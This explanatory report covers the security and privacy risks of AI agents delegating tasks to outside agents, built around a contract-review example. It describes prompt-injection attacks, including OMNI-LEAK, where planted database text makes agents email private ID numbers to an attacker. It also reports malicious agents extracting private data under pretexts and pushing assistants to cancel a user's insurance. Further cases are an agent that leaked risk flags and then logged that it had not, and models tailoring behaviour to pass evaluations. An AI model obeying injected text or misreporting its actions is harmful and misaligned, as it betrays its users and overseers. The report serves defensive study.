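# Security risks of delegating work to third-party AI agents

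## Handing work to an agent you do not control

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by letting a language model choose one action after another. Companies already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. An agent can also hand part of its job to another agent, which may belong to a different company, run on that company's machines and follow instructions that nobody on the hiring side has seen. Most of the concerns are similar to those of hiring an outside contractor, such as what happens to the data, how much access to give and whether the work is any good. A newer concern is that the hiring agent reads the other agent's answer as text, which can change what the hiring agent's language model does next.

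### Agents, loops and context

A language model by itself takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. The context can include instructions, documents, messages and earlier results. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a file search or an email account, and run it repeatedly. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

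*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent's loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions. To book a meeting, for example, the model writes a request to search the calendar. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, the model reads it and writes the next request, and this repeats until the meeting is booked. The owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the context, and the model has to determine which to follow.

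### A contract goes out for review

Suppose a twelve-person company that makes bicycle lights is about to sign with a new battery supplier. The company's assistant is an AI agent with access to its email and files and a small spending allowance. The owner asks the assistant to have the draft contract reviewed. The draft contains unit prices, order volumes, a penalty for late delivery and a cap on the supplier's liability. The mailbox also contains the owner's private notes, including the highest price the company would accept.

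The assistant finds a legal-review agent that another firm runs, sends it the draft, and gets back a list of risky clauses with suggested rewording. The assistant is the client agent and the legal-review agent is the contractor.

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard, in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find each other, delegate tasks and return results. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), which announced that the foundation was taking on the protocol.

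The assistant first needs the contractor's agent card, a small file that gives the agent's name, provider, skills, web address and accepted login methods. According to the A2A project's documentation, the assistant can fetch the card from a fixed path on the operator's website or query a registry that collects cards, or a person can enter the details by hand. The operator writes the card, so a listed skill such as "reviews commercial contracts" is only the operator's claim until somebody checks it.

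*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the exchange that follows. The client sends a message, which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The contractor normally opens a task with its own identifier and reports the task's state as submitted, working, then completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause for more input or for authorisation. The client can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open, or give the contractor an address to notify. The contractor returns the finished product, here the list of clauses, as an "artifact".

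Separate protocols handle payment. Google, PayPal and others introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which each transaction carries a "mandate". *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes the mandate as a signed credential recording what the user authorised, for example a spending limit, and whether a human was present. A mandate can show that the owner agreed to pay for a review, but not that the review was sound. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly distinguishes x402, another payment protocol, from the on-chain registries meant to help agents decide whom to deal with.

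The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is better known than A2A, connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the custom connection that each new data source used to need. The July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits.

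An open market, in which a small company's assistant could pick an unknown legal agent from a directory, is still mostly a prospect. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that A2A is in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. But Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that sell services to other software, got answers from 20,185, and found only 65 providers serving an agent card. Lane's probe would miss cards that firms exchange privately, which may be where much of the activity is. The Agentic AI Foundation's examples of deployments include Huawei's phone assistant passing jobs to agents inside apps, where the parties have dealt with each other beforehand.

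### Contractors, tools and subagents

An agent may call on many things that are not contractors, and the differences decide how much its owner can control.

| | Who runs it | Who chooses the steps | Can it hire a further agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a file search | The company or a vendor | The client agent, call by call | No |
| Hosted model that only answers questions | The model's provider | The client agent; the model just returns text | No |
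| Subagent | The client's own owner | The subagent, under the owner's instructions | Only if the owner allows it |
| Contractor | Another party | The contractor, under its operator's instructions | Yes, perhaps without the client's knowledge |

The company can read a subagent's logs, rewrite its instructions and switch it off, but it can do none of this with a contractor. The designers of A2A started from that limit. Ghumare explains that the client receives a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by who governs the agents. In singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments have no central authority. Subagents belong to the singular tier and contractors to the other two.

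A hosted model raises one of the contractor's problems, since its provider receives whatever the client sends. But it takes no actions of its own and has no further agents to pass the text to. The line between a tool and a contractor is less clear, because a vendor can put a full agent behind what looks to the client like a simple "review this document" function. The client's exposure depends on who runs the software behind the function and how much autonomy that software has, not on the name of the protocol.

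### Data out, authority out, results in

The contractor receives data when the assistant sends the draft and each time the assistant answers a follow-up question. It receives authority when it is allowed to act on the company's behalf, for example by opening a shared folder, editing the draft in place, or spending money. The results it sends back are the list of clauses and the suggested wording.

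The task states in A2A match this division fairly well. A contractor waiting for input is asking for data, one waiting for authorisation is asking for authority, and the artifact is the result. A single item can belong under two headings. For example, if the assistant sends a link to the company's contracts folder instead of a copy of the draft, it hands over both the draft and standing permission to fetch anything else in the folder.

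The results an outside agent returns can cause harm even though nothing leaves the company, because the assistant acts on them. A bad suggestion can end up in the signed contract, and the assistant can mistake a sentence buried in the review for an instruction.

### Four kinds of bad contractor

A careless contractor makes honest mistakes, such as overlooking the liability cap, citing a statute that does not exist, or leaving the draft in an unprotected log. Reid and colleagues list the usual failings of language-model agents: they fabricate answers, lose track of the task over long contexts, react to small changes in wording, and misstate how confident they are.

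A self-interested contractor puts its operator's interests ahead of the client's. If the operator charges per problem found, the agent may flag twenty harmless clauses. The operator might also run a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or keep the draft to improve its own product. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to someone whose motives differ from its own and who may withhold information or act against the principal's intent. Here "agent" means anyone who acts for another, human or software. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that most present-day AI agents have no hidden agenda, but notes experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to pass evaluations. A contractor can work against its client even if the model has no agenda of its own, because the operator has interests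 and writes the instructions.

A compromised contractor is an agent that an attacker has subverted, though its operator is honest. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that are hostile when they join a system from agents that start out benign and are compromised while running, for instance through prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. The legal-review agent reads documents from many customers, and one of those documents could carry such text. If the agent obeyed it, the agent's name, certificates and track record would still be genuine.

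A malicious contractor is harmful by design. Someone may have set it up to collect commercial contracts, or someone on the supplier's side may be running it to learn how the bicycle company negotiates. It may still do excellent work for months. In the model of Laws and colleagues, attackers can vary their behaviour with the situation, so a client can infer little from good conduct on small jobs about how the contractor will behave on a large one.

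The assistant can seldom tell from a single bad answer which of the four it has hired. A missing warning about the liability cap looks the same whether the cause was a weak model or a bribe. But the remedies differ considerably. The threat of losing money may deter a self-interested operator, but it won't stop an attacker who has taken over an honest operator's agent.

### Which jobs are risky to hand over

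The risk of delegating depends on the task as well as the contractor. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, of which three matter most for security. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome; they rate mathematical proofs as easy to check and open-ended research as hard. Reversibility is how fully the effects can be undone. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. Contextuality is how much outside information the task needs and how sensitive that information is. A client can give a task that needs little information to a contractor it barely trusts, but a task that needs a lot exposes more private material.

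These properties of a task vary independently, so a task that is easy to check may still be hard to undo. Turning a public price list into a spreadsheet is easy to check, easy to redo and reveals nothing. Paying the battery supplier's deposit needs little context, and a bank statement shows whether the right sum arrived, but money sent to the wrong account may never come back.

The contract review does badly on two counts. First, Reid and colleagues single out law as a field where checking the output takes a qualified practitioner, and the bicycle company doesn't have one. Second, the advice improves with context. A reviewer who knew the company's cash position and price ceiling could say which clauses are worth contesting, but those are the facts the company most wants to keep private.

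The owner can ignore any of the review's suggestions until the contract is signed, but no one can make the contractor's operator forget the prices. Even a job that changes nothing in the client's systems can therefore have an irreversible step, in this case the disclosure at the start.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition, under which a client delegates a task only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until the pieces can be verified. Some of the review would split this way, such as the mechanical check that every cross-reference points to a real clause. But deciding whether the liability cap is reasonable for a company of this size takes judgement, and it is hard to see how to break that decision into smaller checkable questions. For work like that, the rule mostly helps the client recognise when not to delegate.

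An agent can do a job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Finding, negotiating with and checking a contractor all take work, so it is often more efficient to do short, low-stakes jobs directly. When a client agent does hire a contractor, Tomašev and colleagues want the terms fixed before work starts: who may see private data, how the client will monitor progress, and whether the contractor may break the job up and subcontract it. The subcontracting term is easy to forget, but Laws and colleagues point out that agents can forward task descriptions and sensitive material down a chain without the original requester knowing.

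### Six bases of trust

What could justify sending the draft to a stranger at all? Hu and Rong compare six bases on which protocols let one agent trust another:

- Brief: a verifiable credential, typically one that a third party has signed, such as a certificate from an auditor.
- Claim: the contractor's own description of itself, as on an agent card.
- Proof: cryptographic evidence of what the contractor ran or computed.
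- Stake: money the contractor deposits and forfeits if it misbehaves.
- Reputation: ratings and feedback from earlier clients.
- Constraint: technical limits on what the contractor can do, whatever its intentions.

Their comparison analyzes protocol designs, without experiments, and mainly concludes that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend combining several and requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. They read A2A as relying mostly on claim and constraint, with some help from ordinary web certificates and login tokens. That suits companies that already know each other and can keep a list of approved partners, but it gives little assurance to a company hiring from an open directory. The stable version of A2A has since added signed agent cards, which make it harder to impersonate a contractor or tamper with its card. A signed card can still contain a false description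 of the agent's skills.

Constraint works against all four kinds of bad contractor because the client does not have to guess which kind it has hired. However, it works only within the client's own systems. The bicycle company can keep the legal-review agent out of its mailbox and bank account, but it has no technical way to limit what the operator does with a readable copy of the draft.

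## How data leaks to a contractor

The bicycle company has to share some confidential material with the legal-review agent to get it reviewed, so its assistant can't follow a rule such as "send nothing secret." The assistant needs a way to distinguish the disclosures the job requires from leaks.

### What counts as a leak

Data leaks when it reaches a party that did not need it for the task, or when a party uses it for something beyond the task. This definition draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can appropriately share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

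Applying the theory means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes. In the contract review, the assistant sends the draft and the legal-review agent's operator receives it. Part of the draft is about the battery supplier, which may have quoted its prices in confidence, so sharing the draft could breach the supplier's expectations as well as the company's. The terms might be that the operator uses the draft only for this review and then deletes it. Training its product on the draft would then be a leak, even though the operator received the draft properly.

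Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *CONVERSE*, divide what an assistant knows about its user into data unrelated to the task, data related to the task but private, and data that is useful but should go out only in a vaguer form. Adding the facts that the reviewer needs exactly, the company's mailbox sorts roughly like this:

| Fact | Does the reviewer need it? | What the assistant should send |
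|---|---|---|
| Late-delivery penalty and liability cap | Yes, word for word | The clauses |
| Unit prices and order volumes | Only roughly | "The contract is worth about €150,000 a year" |
| How long the company could last without batteries | Only roughly | "A delay of over a month would be serious" |
| The highest price the owner would accept | No, though it concerns the same deal | Nothing |
| A colleague's medical appointment | No | Nothing |

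The reviewer needs the approximate value of the contract to judge whether a liability cap is high or low for the size of the deal. But if the owner also wants the formula for price increases checked, the reviewer may need the exact prices. Which data the reviewer needs depends on what the owner meant by "have the contract reviewed", which the owner probably never spelled out. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the semantic boundary problem and lists it among the reasons why limiting data is harder for agents than for conventional software, where a form has fixed fields.

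### Four routes

Data can reach the wrong party by at least four routes, and most of them do not need a malicious contractor.

| Route | In the contract review | Does it need a malicious contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends too much | The assistant forwards the whole email thread, with the owner's notes at the bottom | No |
| The contractor asks for more | The reviewer requests the owner's price ceiling "for benchmarking" | Usually, though an honest agent may also ask for more than it needs |
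| Nobody checks a channel | The price ceiling appears in a task message or a log, but not in the finished review | No, and an outsider can exploit it |
| The contractor misuses what it has | The operator keeps or resells the draft, or passes it to a subcontractor | No, carelessness or self-interest is enough |

### Sending too much at the start

*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for their user, tests for three mistakes. An agent may pick up private items, such as a neighbouring file, because they sit next to the right one on the screen. It may respond to a vague instruction by sending everything it can see. Or it may send every recipient the same content, even though some of it is appropriate only for certain recipients. The assistant could easily make all three mistakes with a folder called "Battery supplier".

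In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported a joint test of data leakage with no attacker present. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, tested three unnamed models on 12 routine office tasks, including onboarding staff, handling refunds and booking flights. Each institute built its own version of the test, with working email, files, databases and chat. Another model played the user and graded the results against a checklist for each task. Every model attempted every task ten times in each version, for a total of 720 attempts.

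Two of the tasks resemble hiring a contractor. In one, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who attended, including people from another company. The notes also recorded that the agent's own side was considering suing that company, which only colleagues were supposed to know. In the other, the agent had to pass a customer's request to two outside partners. One partner was not allowed to see the customer's identity or payment method, and the other was not allowed to see the contract terms or payment status.

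The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But each attempt could fail at many points, and only 15% to 58% of attempts were both fully correct and fully safe. The agents were good at recognising passwords and access keys, but worse when the sensitivity of a fact depended on who was asking. In one task, a pushy customer demanded to know who supplied a delayed laptop and at what price. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models handled the order perfectly every time but also broke at least one safety rule every time, while the third never broke any.

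Some agents stated a rule in their reasoning and then broke it. In a refund case, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer, and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. A client therefore has to check the messages its agent sent, because the agent's own record of them may be wrong.

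The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. On the Singapore tasks, the best model's attempts were fully correct and safe 58% of the time in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's, though both institutes were trying to run the same tasks. The recipients were also simulated customers, colleagues and partner firms, not AI contractors that could reply and ask for more.

### Asking for more under a pretext

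Gomaa and colleagues tested what happens when an outside agent does ask for private data. In their test, an assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar, medical history and financial records negotiates with an outside agent that sells travel, property or insurance services. The outside agent is malicious or compromised, but it can only talk to the assistant and cannot alter the assistant's model or instructions.

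There are 12 fictional users, four in each of the three domains, and 864 attacks. Of these attacks, 611 try to extract private data and 253 try to get the assistant to do something harmful. Each privacy attack pairs a particular fact with a plausible reason for wanting it. About 34% of the privacy attacks target unrelated data, 29% target related but private data, and 36% target data that the assistant should share only in a vaguer form. An email from a house-hunter's partner contains all three kinds. Her father's job title is unrelated to buying a house. The couple's fertility appointment is related to how many bedrooms they want, but the estate agent does not need to know about it. The couple's incomes and savings matter to the purchase, but the estate agent only needs to know that they can afford the price range.

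An attack on privacy succeeded if the private wording turned up in the assistant's messages to the outside agent, as judged by GPT-5. The paper gives figures for all seven models only in the travel domain:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the travel plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
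| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

The paper's headline ranges, 37% to 88% for privacy and 2% to 60% for security, combine some of these figures with averages over all three domains. The paper reports those averages for four of the models.

In the paper's insurance and property tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 91% to 94% of the time for data it should have given only in approximate form, 78% to 83% for related but private data, and 58% to 72% for unrelated data. The assistant was thus worst at protecting the facts it had a legitimate reason to discuss. In the contract review, those would be the unit prices and volumes, for which it should give rough figures, even though sharing the spreadsheet is easier.

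The researchers also read seven of the conversations closely. The outside agent typically did some useful work first, then asked for the private fact in its second or third message and called the request a standard procedure. In one conversation it recommended places in Greece for climbing and diving, then asked for the user's medical insurance number to arrange "pre-authorization". In another it asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear for a safety assessment. Saying that the user owned climbing and diving equipment would have been enough, but the assistant supplied the dates, prices and shop. The assistants never questioned whether the supposed requirement existed, though they had no trusted source to check it against, which a real assistant might have.

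The security attacks used similar methods to make the assistant act against its user. About 61% were attempts to sell the user something unsuitable or too expensive, 25% to cancel things the user already had, and 15% to send harmful emails in the user's name. In one case, a user asked whether their sports insurance was adequate and how to improve it. The outside agent proposed an upgrade and said the old cover would now be redundant. The assistant then cancelled the sports cover and some extended medical cover without checking that the new policy covered the same activities.

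Resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to the other. Across all three domains, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed private data in 73% of privacy attacks, but only 11% of security attacks succeeded against it. This is probably because the model treats cancelling a policy as a consequential step but answering a question as part of the conversation.

### Do more capable agents leak more?

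Gomaa and colleagues concluded that more capable models leak more, because an assistant that tailors a plan well also draws on more of the user's data. If that were generally true, clients would have to choose between good service and privacy, and the problem would get worse as models improved. The table only partly supports this conclusion, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed far more of the travel plan than o3-mini but leaked about as much. Newer models have also replaced all seven that were tested.

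*Loose Lips* (October 2026) reports the same connection with no attacker involved. Sharma and colleagues set up 4,410 combinations of two fictional people and a reason for them to talk, such as a tenant negotiating with a landlord. A separate agent represented each person and knew an average of 147 facts about them. The researchers then measured what share of the facts required for the task the first agent passed on, and what share it passed on of the facts it should have withheld.

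The study tested seven fairly small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, often used to measure its size) passed on 41% of the required facts and 4.0% of the inappropriate ones. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 26% and 0.9%. None of the models shared much of what was needed while leaking little, and an agent that shares more of the required facts will tend to leak more of the inappropriate ones too. Larger models did not always share more. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model passed on less of both kinds of information than the 4-billion one.

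Longer conversations increased leakage in some models but not all. Without any privacy instructions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked about three times as much over six turns as over one, Llama 3.1 8B leaked 1.4 times as much, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked no more. Most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two. Average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% regardless of which model was on the receiving side. The client's behavior therefore seems to determine most of the leakage when the other party is honest.

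The best evidence on recent models suggests that agents can leak data at very different rates even when they complete tasks about equally well. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that involved moving information between applications such as email, documents and calendars. Each agent completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks, but the share of tasks in which agents sent protected information to someone who should not have it ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models in the test, were among those that leaked least often. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked the most.

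Those rates are much higher than one should expect in everyday work, because the researchers phrased the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so the leak rate also depends on the software around the model. Repeating each task five times raised the share that leaked at least once by 4 to 19 percentage points, and a company that sends out similar jobs every week is in effect repeating the task.

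The agents in this test protected obviously sensitive data much better than other data. On average, they leaked 17% of credit-card details, 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. The bicycle company's price ceiling, written in an informal note, looks more like a preference than a card number, so an agent may be more likely to leak it.

Training may explain some of the differences between models. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trained small models on people's judgements of what an agent should share. One of them tied with GPT-5.4-mini for the lowest leak rate, 38.3%, on an older privacy test that the training had not used. Larger commercial models leaked more. The newer results suggest that developers can reduce leaking, and that a client can learn little about an agent's tendency to leak from how well it does the job.

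### Messages, logs and shared memory

A person checking an agent's work usually looks at the finished product. The legal-review agent's list of clauses might contain nothing private, even though the assistant's request to the agent included the price ceiling. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how much such a check would miss.

The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, including some about analysing contracts. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, but the task required only three. Two experts in the relevant field rated which facts were necessary. Five models each carried out every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated to a worker. The researchers identified seven channels through which data could leak: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool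 outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. They measured the final output, messages and shared memory at full scale, which gave 4,979 usable records.

| Where an unneeded fact appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

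Delegation reduced leaks in the final output but increased them across the whole system. In 41.7% of all runs, the output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained leaked data. Checking only the outputs would have missed about three in five of the runs that leaked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but it leaked in 28.1% of its messages to the worker, compared with 3.3% of its final outputs. Logs and tool inputs were no safer in a smaller sample, where agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

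Ordinary privacy filters did little to prevent this. In a separate set of scenarios, one filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but did nothing for the internal channels, because it didn't scan them. Filters that look for fixed patterns can also miss paraphrases. In 82% of detected leaks, the agent had paraphrased the fact, for example by writing that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes when the record gave only a diagnostic code.

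Both agents in these tests belonged to the same system. El Yagoubi and colleagues still count messages between them as leaks under a strict rule that each agent should see only what it needs. Some owners might reasonably object that a message between their own agents harms nobody, but that objection doesn't apply when the worker is a contractor, because the message that delegates the task then goes to another company. The 68.8% figure is therefore more relevant to the bicycle company than the 27.2% figure. A relay or hosting provider between the two companies may also be able to read the message.

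Attackers made little difference to these rates. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. The absolute rate is less certain, because a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also with no attacker, found leaks in 28% to 35% of runs, and all five models in the main study are now old.

An attacker can still use these channels to reach data that no agent would send unprompted. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator, a client agent that divides a task among several others. One of these agents looked things up in a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public part and a private part containing social security numbers. Access controls let the database agent open the private part only when the person asking had permission.

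The attacker had no permission to see the private numbers but could add text to the public part of the database. When an authorised employee later asked an innocent question, the database agent read the planted text and followed it as an instruction. It fetched the private numbers and got the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed but didn't prevent the leak, because the request came from an authorised employee.

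Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. With GPT-4.1, it succeeded once in every 17 to 56 questions. It almost never worked on o4-mini and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in the basic set-up. Even a low rate can matter, because at one success in 500 questions, a company of 100 people who each asked one question a day would lose the data within about a week.

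In one variation of the experiment, the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4 the orchestrator and gave the database and email jobs to GPT-4.1-mini. The attack then succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had rephrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator no longer recognised it as suspicious. All the agents belonged to one owner and none was malicious. But the result suggests that a client with a robust model can still lose its data through a contractor with a weak one, if the client has access to something worth stealing and acts on the contractor's replies.

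### After the contractor has the data

The legal-review agent might receive the right version of the draft and still leak it later. Its operator could be dishonest and sell market data on battery prices, or could keep the draft in a log for years because nobody set a deletion date. The agent could also carry memory over from one job to the next. If the battery supplier used the same agent, the company's questions about the liability cap could influence the advice the supplier receives.

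*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) separates direct disclosure from two kinds that build up through a network of agents. Disclosure is cumulative when pieces of data that are harmless alone reveal something sensitive together. If the company asks the same reviewer about a supply contract in March, a bank loan in April and a lease in May, the operator could work out how much cash the company has. Disclosure is transitive when a legitimate recipient passes the data on to someone who should not have it. For example, the reviewer might hire a translation agent for an annex in Chinese and send that agent the whole contract.

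The paper proposes judging each disclosure before the data moves, based on the later tasks that will use it. This suits an orchestrator that planned all the tasks itself, but it is much harder for the bicycle company, which cannot see the contractor's plan and may not know that a translator is involved.

Few measurements of this route exist. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, argues that a complete test would cover whether an agent keeps secrets, how it handles memory across sessions, and whether it respects consent and limits on what data is used for and who receives it. It finds that few existing tests cover more than two or three of the aspects it lists. Even a good test of an agent would not reveal what its operator does with the stored files. The company can demand deletion in the terms of the job, but it would have only the operator's word that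 the files were deleted.

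## Sending less data to a contractor

The bicycle company can't check whether the legal-review agent's operator has deleted a file, but its assistant can prevent many leaks before the job starts by choosing which facts to leave out of the contractor's copy of the request.

### A trusted model in the middle

In privacy-conscious delegation, a weaker model that the user trusts stands between the user and a stronger model that the user doesn't trust. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) defines the task and presents an early system for it. The trusted "local" model reads the private request and writes a less revealing one. The untrusted "remote" model answers the new request without seeing the original. The local model then combines that answer with the private details to produce the final result.

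In the contract review, the local model would be part of the assistant, and the legal-review agent would take the remote model's place. The local model has to run on a machine the company controls or with a provider it already trusts with its files. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, that model's provider sees the owner's notes before any rewriting.

The usual measure of leakage is a simple fraction:

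leakage = private items that appear in anything sent out ÷ private items in the original request

Suppose the assistant starts from this passage:

> Fennel Lights plans to buy 40,000 batteries a year from Corvo Cells at €3.75 each, and would go up to €4.20. Is a liability cap of €20,000 reasonable?

Count five private items: the two company names, the volume, the price and the price ceiling. The local model sends this instead:

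> A small manufacturer plans to buy batteries worth about €150,000 a year from Corvo Cells. Is a liability cap of €20,000 reasonable?

Only the supplier's name remains, so leakage is 1/5, or 20%. If the assistant supplies the volume when the contractor asks for it, leakage rises to 2/5, or 40%. But the contractor can then divide €150,000 by 40,000 to get the unit price, which the assistant never sent and the measure doesn't count. The measure also gives the supplier's name the same weight as the price ceiling, though leaking the ceiling would harm the company far more.

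### Rewriting requests and sorting sentences

Li and colleagues tested PAPILLON on real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They collected 901 requests that contained private details, mostly job applications, company finances and pasted emails, and set aside 237 for the final test. They used an automated search to find the wordings of the local model's instructions that scored best on answer quality minus leakage, with a bonus for well-formed requests. An answer counted as keeping its quality if another model judged it at least as good as ChatGPT's original.

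The best version used Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. The search raised its quality score from 71.8% to 85.5% and cut leakage from 17.4% to 7.5%.

| What produced the answer | Requests that kept their quality | Private items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, private items blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
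| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Blacking out the private items and sending the request to the stronger model gave worse answers than using the local model alone. PAPILLON did better than the local model by four percentage points, or nine or ten requests out of 237, but the judge that scored the answers agreed with human raters only about two-thirds of the time. Both models are now old, and a company with a better local model might gain less by sending its requests out.

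Some of the rewrites failed. PAPILLON turned one request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport. Another local model, Mistral Small, protected company names less well than people's names, and pasted text less well than what users wrote about themselves. Both weaknesses would apply to a pasted draft contract that names companies.

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, left the wording alone and trained a small model to sort sentences. The sorter reads the whole request, then decides sentence by sentence what to send to the remote model and what to keep for the local one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out choices and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward:

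reward = quality − 5 × leakage²

Quality is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as the remote model's answer to the full request, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for leaks is five times the square of the fraction of private items leaked. Leaking one item in five subtracts 0.2, which is worthwhile if it raises quality from 0 to 1. Leaking half of them subtracts 1.25, more than a good answer adds. Without the squaring, average quality barely changed, but the sorter sent out more than 80% of the private items in 16.2% of test requests, up from 1.1%.

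On PAPILLON's test requests, with the same two models, Privacy-R1 kept quality 86.1% of the time and leaked 4.5% of private items. Its advantage over PAPILLON was larger on a new medical set of 1,020 anonymised patient messages to which GPT-5 had added names, dates and clinics. There, Privacy-R1 kept quality 89.5% of the time and leaked 5.1% of private items, compared with 82.0% and 9.2% for PAPILLON. A cruder sorter, which had learned to withhold every sentence containing personal data, leaked only 2.5% but kept quality 70.5% of the time.

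The paper seems to overstate Privacy-R1's gain over the local model alone on the older test. It puts the local model at 71.8%, which would make the gain 14 points. But that score and those for three other local models are identical to PAPILLON's scores before the search improved its instructions. Li and colleagues measured the local model alone at 81.5%, so the real gain is probably closer to five points.

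An owner can make the sorter more cautious by raising the 5 in the reward. With another local model, raising it to 20 cut leakage on the medical set from 12.0% to 1.2%, but also lowered quality from 88.4% to 79.2%. Sorting whole sentences would work poorly for a contract, though, because a single sentence may contain the liability cap, the supplier's name and the price.

### Asking what the contractor needs

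PAPILLON and Privacy-R1 both start from a list of private items and penalize sending any of them. But the reviewer can't do the job without the liability cap, which is also confidential. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) applies contextual integrity to delegation by replacing the question "is this personal data?" with "does the remote model need this for the task?" Under this test, a user's peanut allergy should be included in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a program that renames files.

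The DelegateCI-Bench test set contains 3,167 requests, each with a list of the details the task needs and a list of sensitive details it doesn't need. Of the 2,217 general requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most from plans that fixed both lists in advance, and 345 come from real conversations. The other 950 requests are medical exam questions to which the researchers added irrelevant personal details.

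Huang and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite requests, again by reinforcement learning but with a harsher reward. A rewrite that includes even one needless detail, word for word or closely paraphrased, scores −1 however useful the rest is. Otherwise, the score depends on the share of needed details it keeps, raised to a power below one. With a power of one half, for example, keeping one of four needed details scores 0.5 and keeping all four scores 1, so the model learns early to keep some details rather than send almost nothing. A length penalty stops it from padding the request.

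The rewriter was tested on 1,600 requests that were not in its training data. In the runs below, the remote model was GPT-4o and the local model was Llama 3.1 8B. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that finds personal data by type and masks it.

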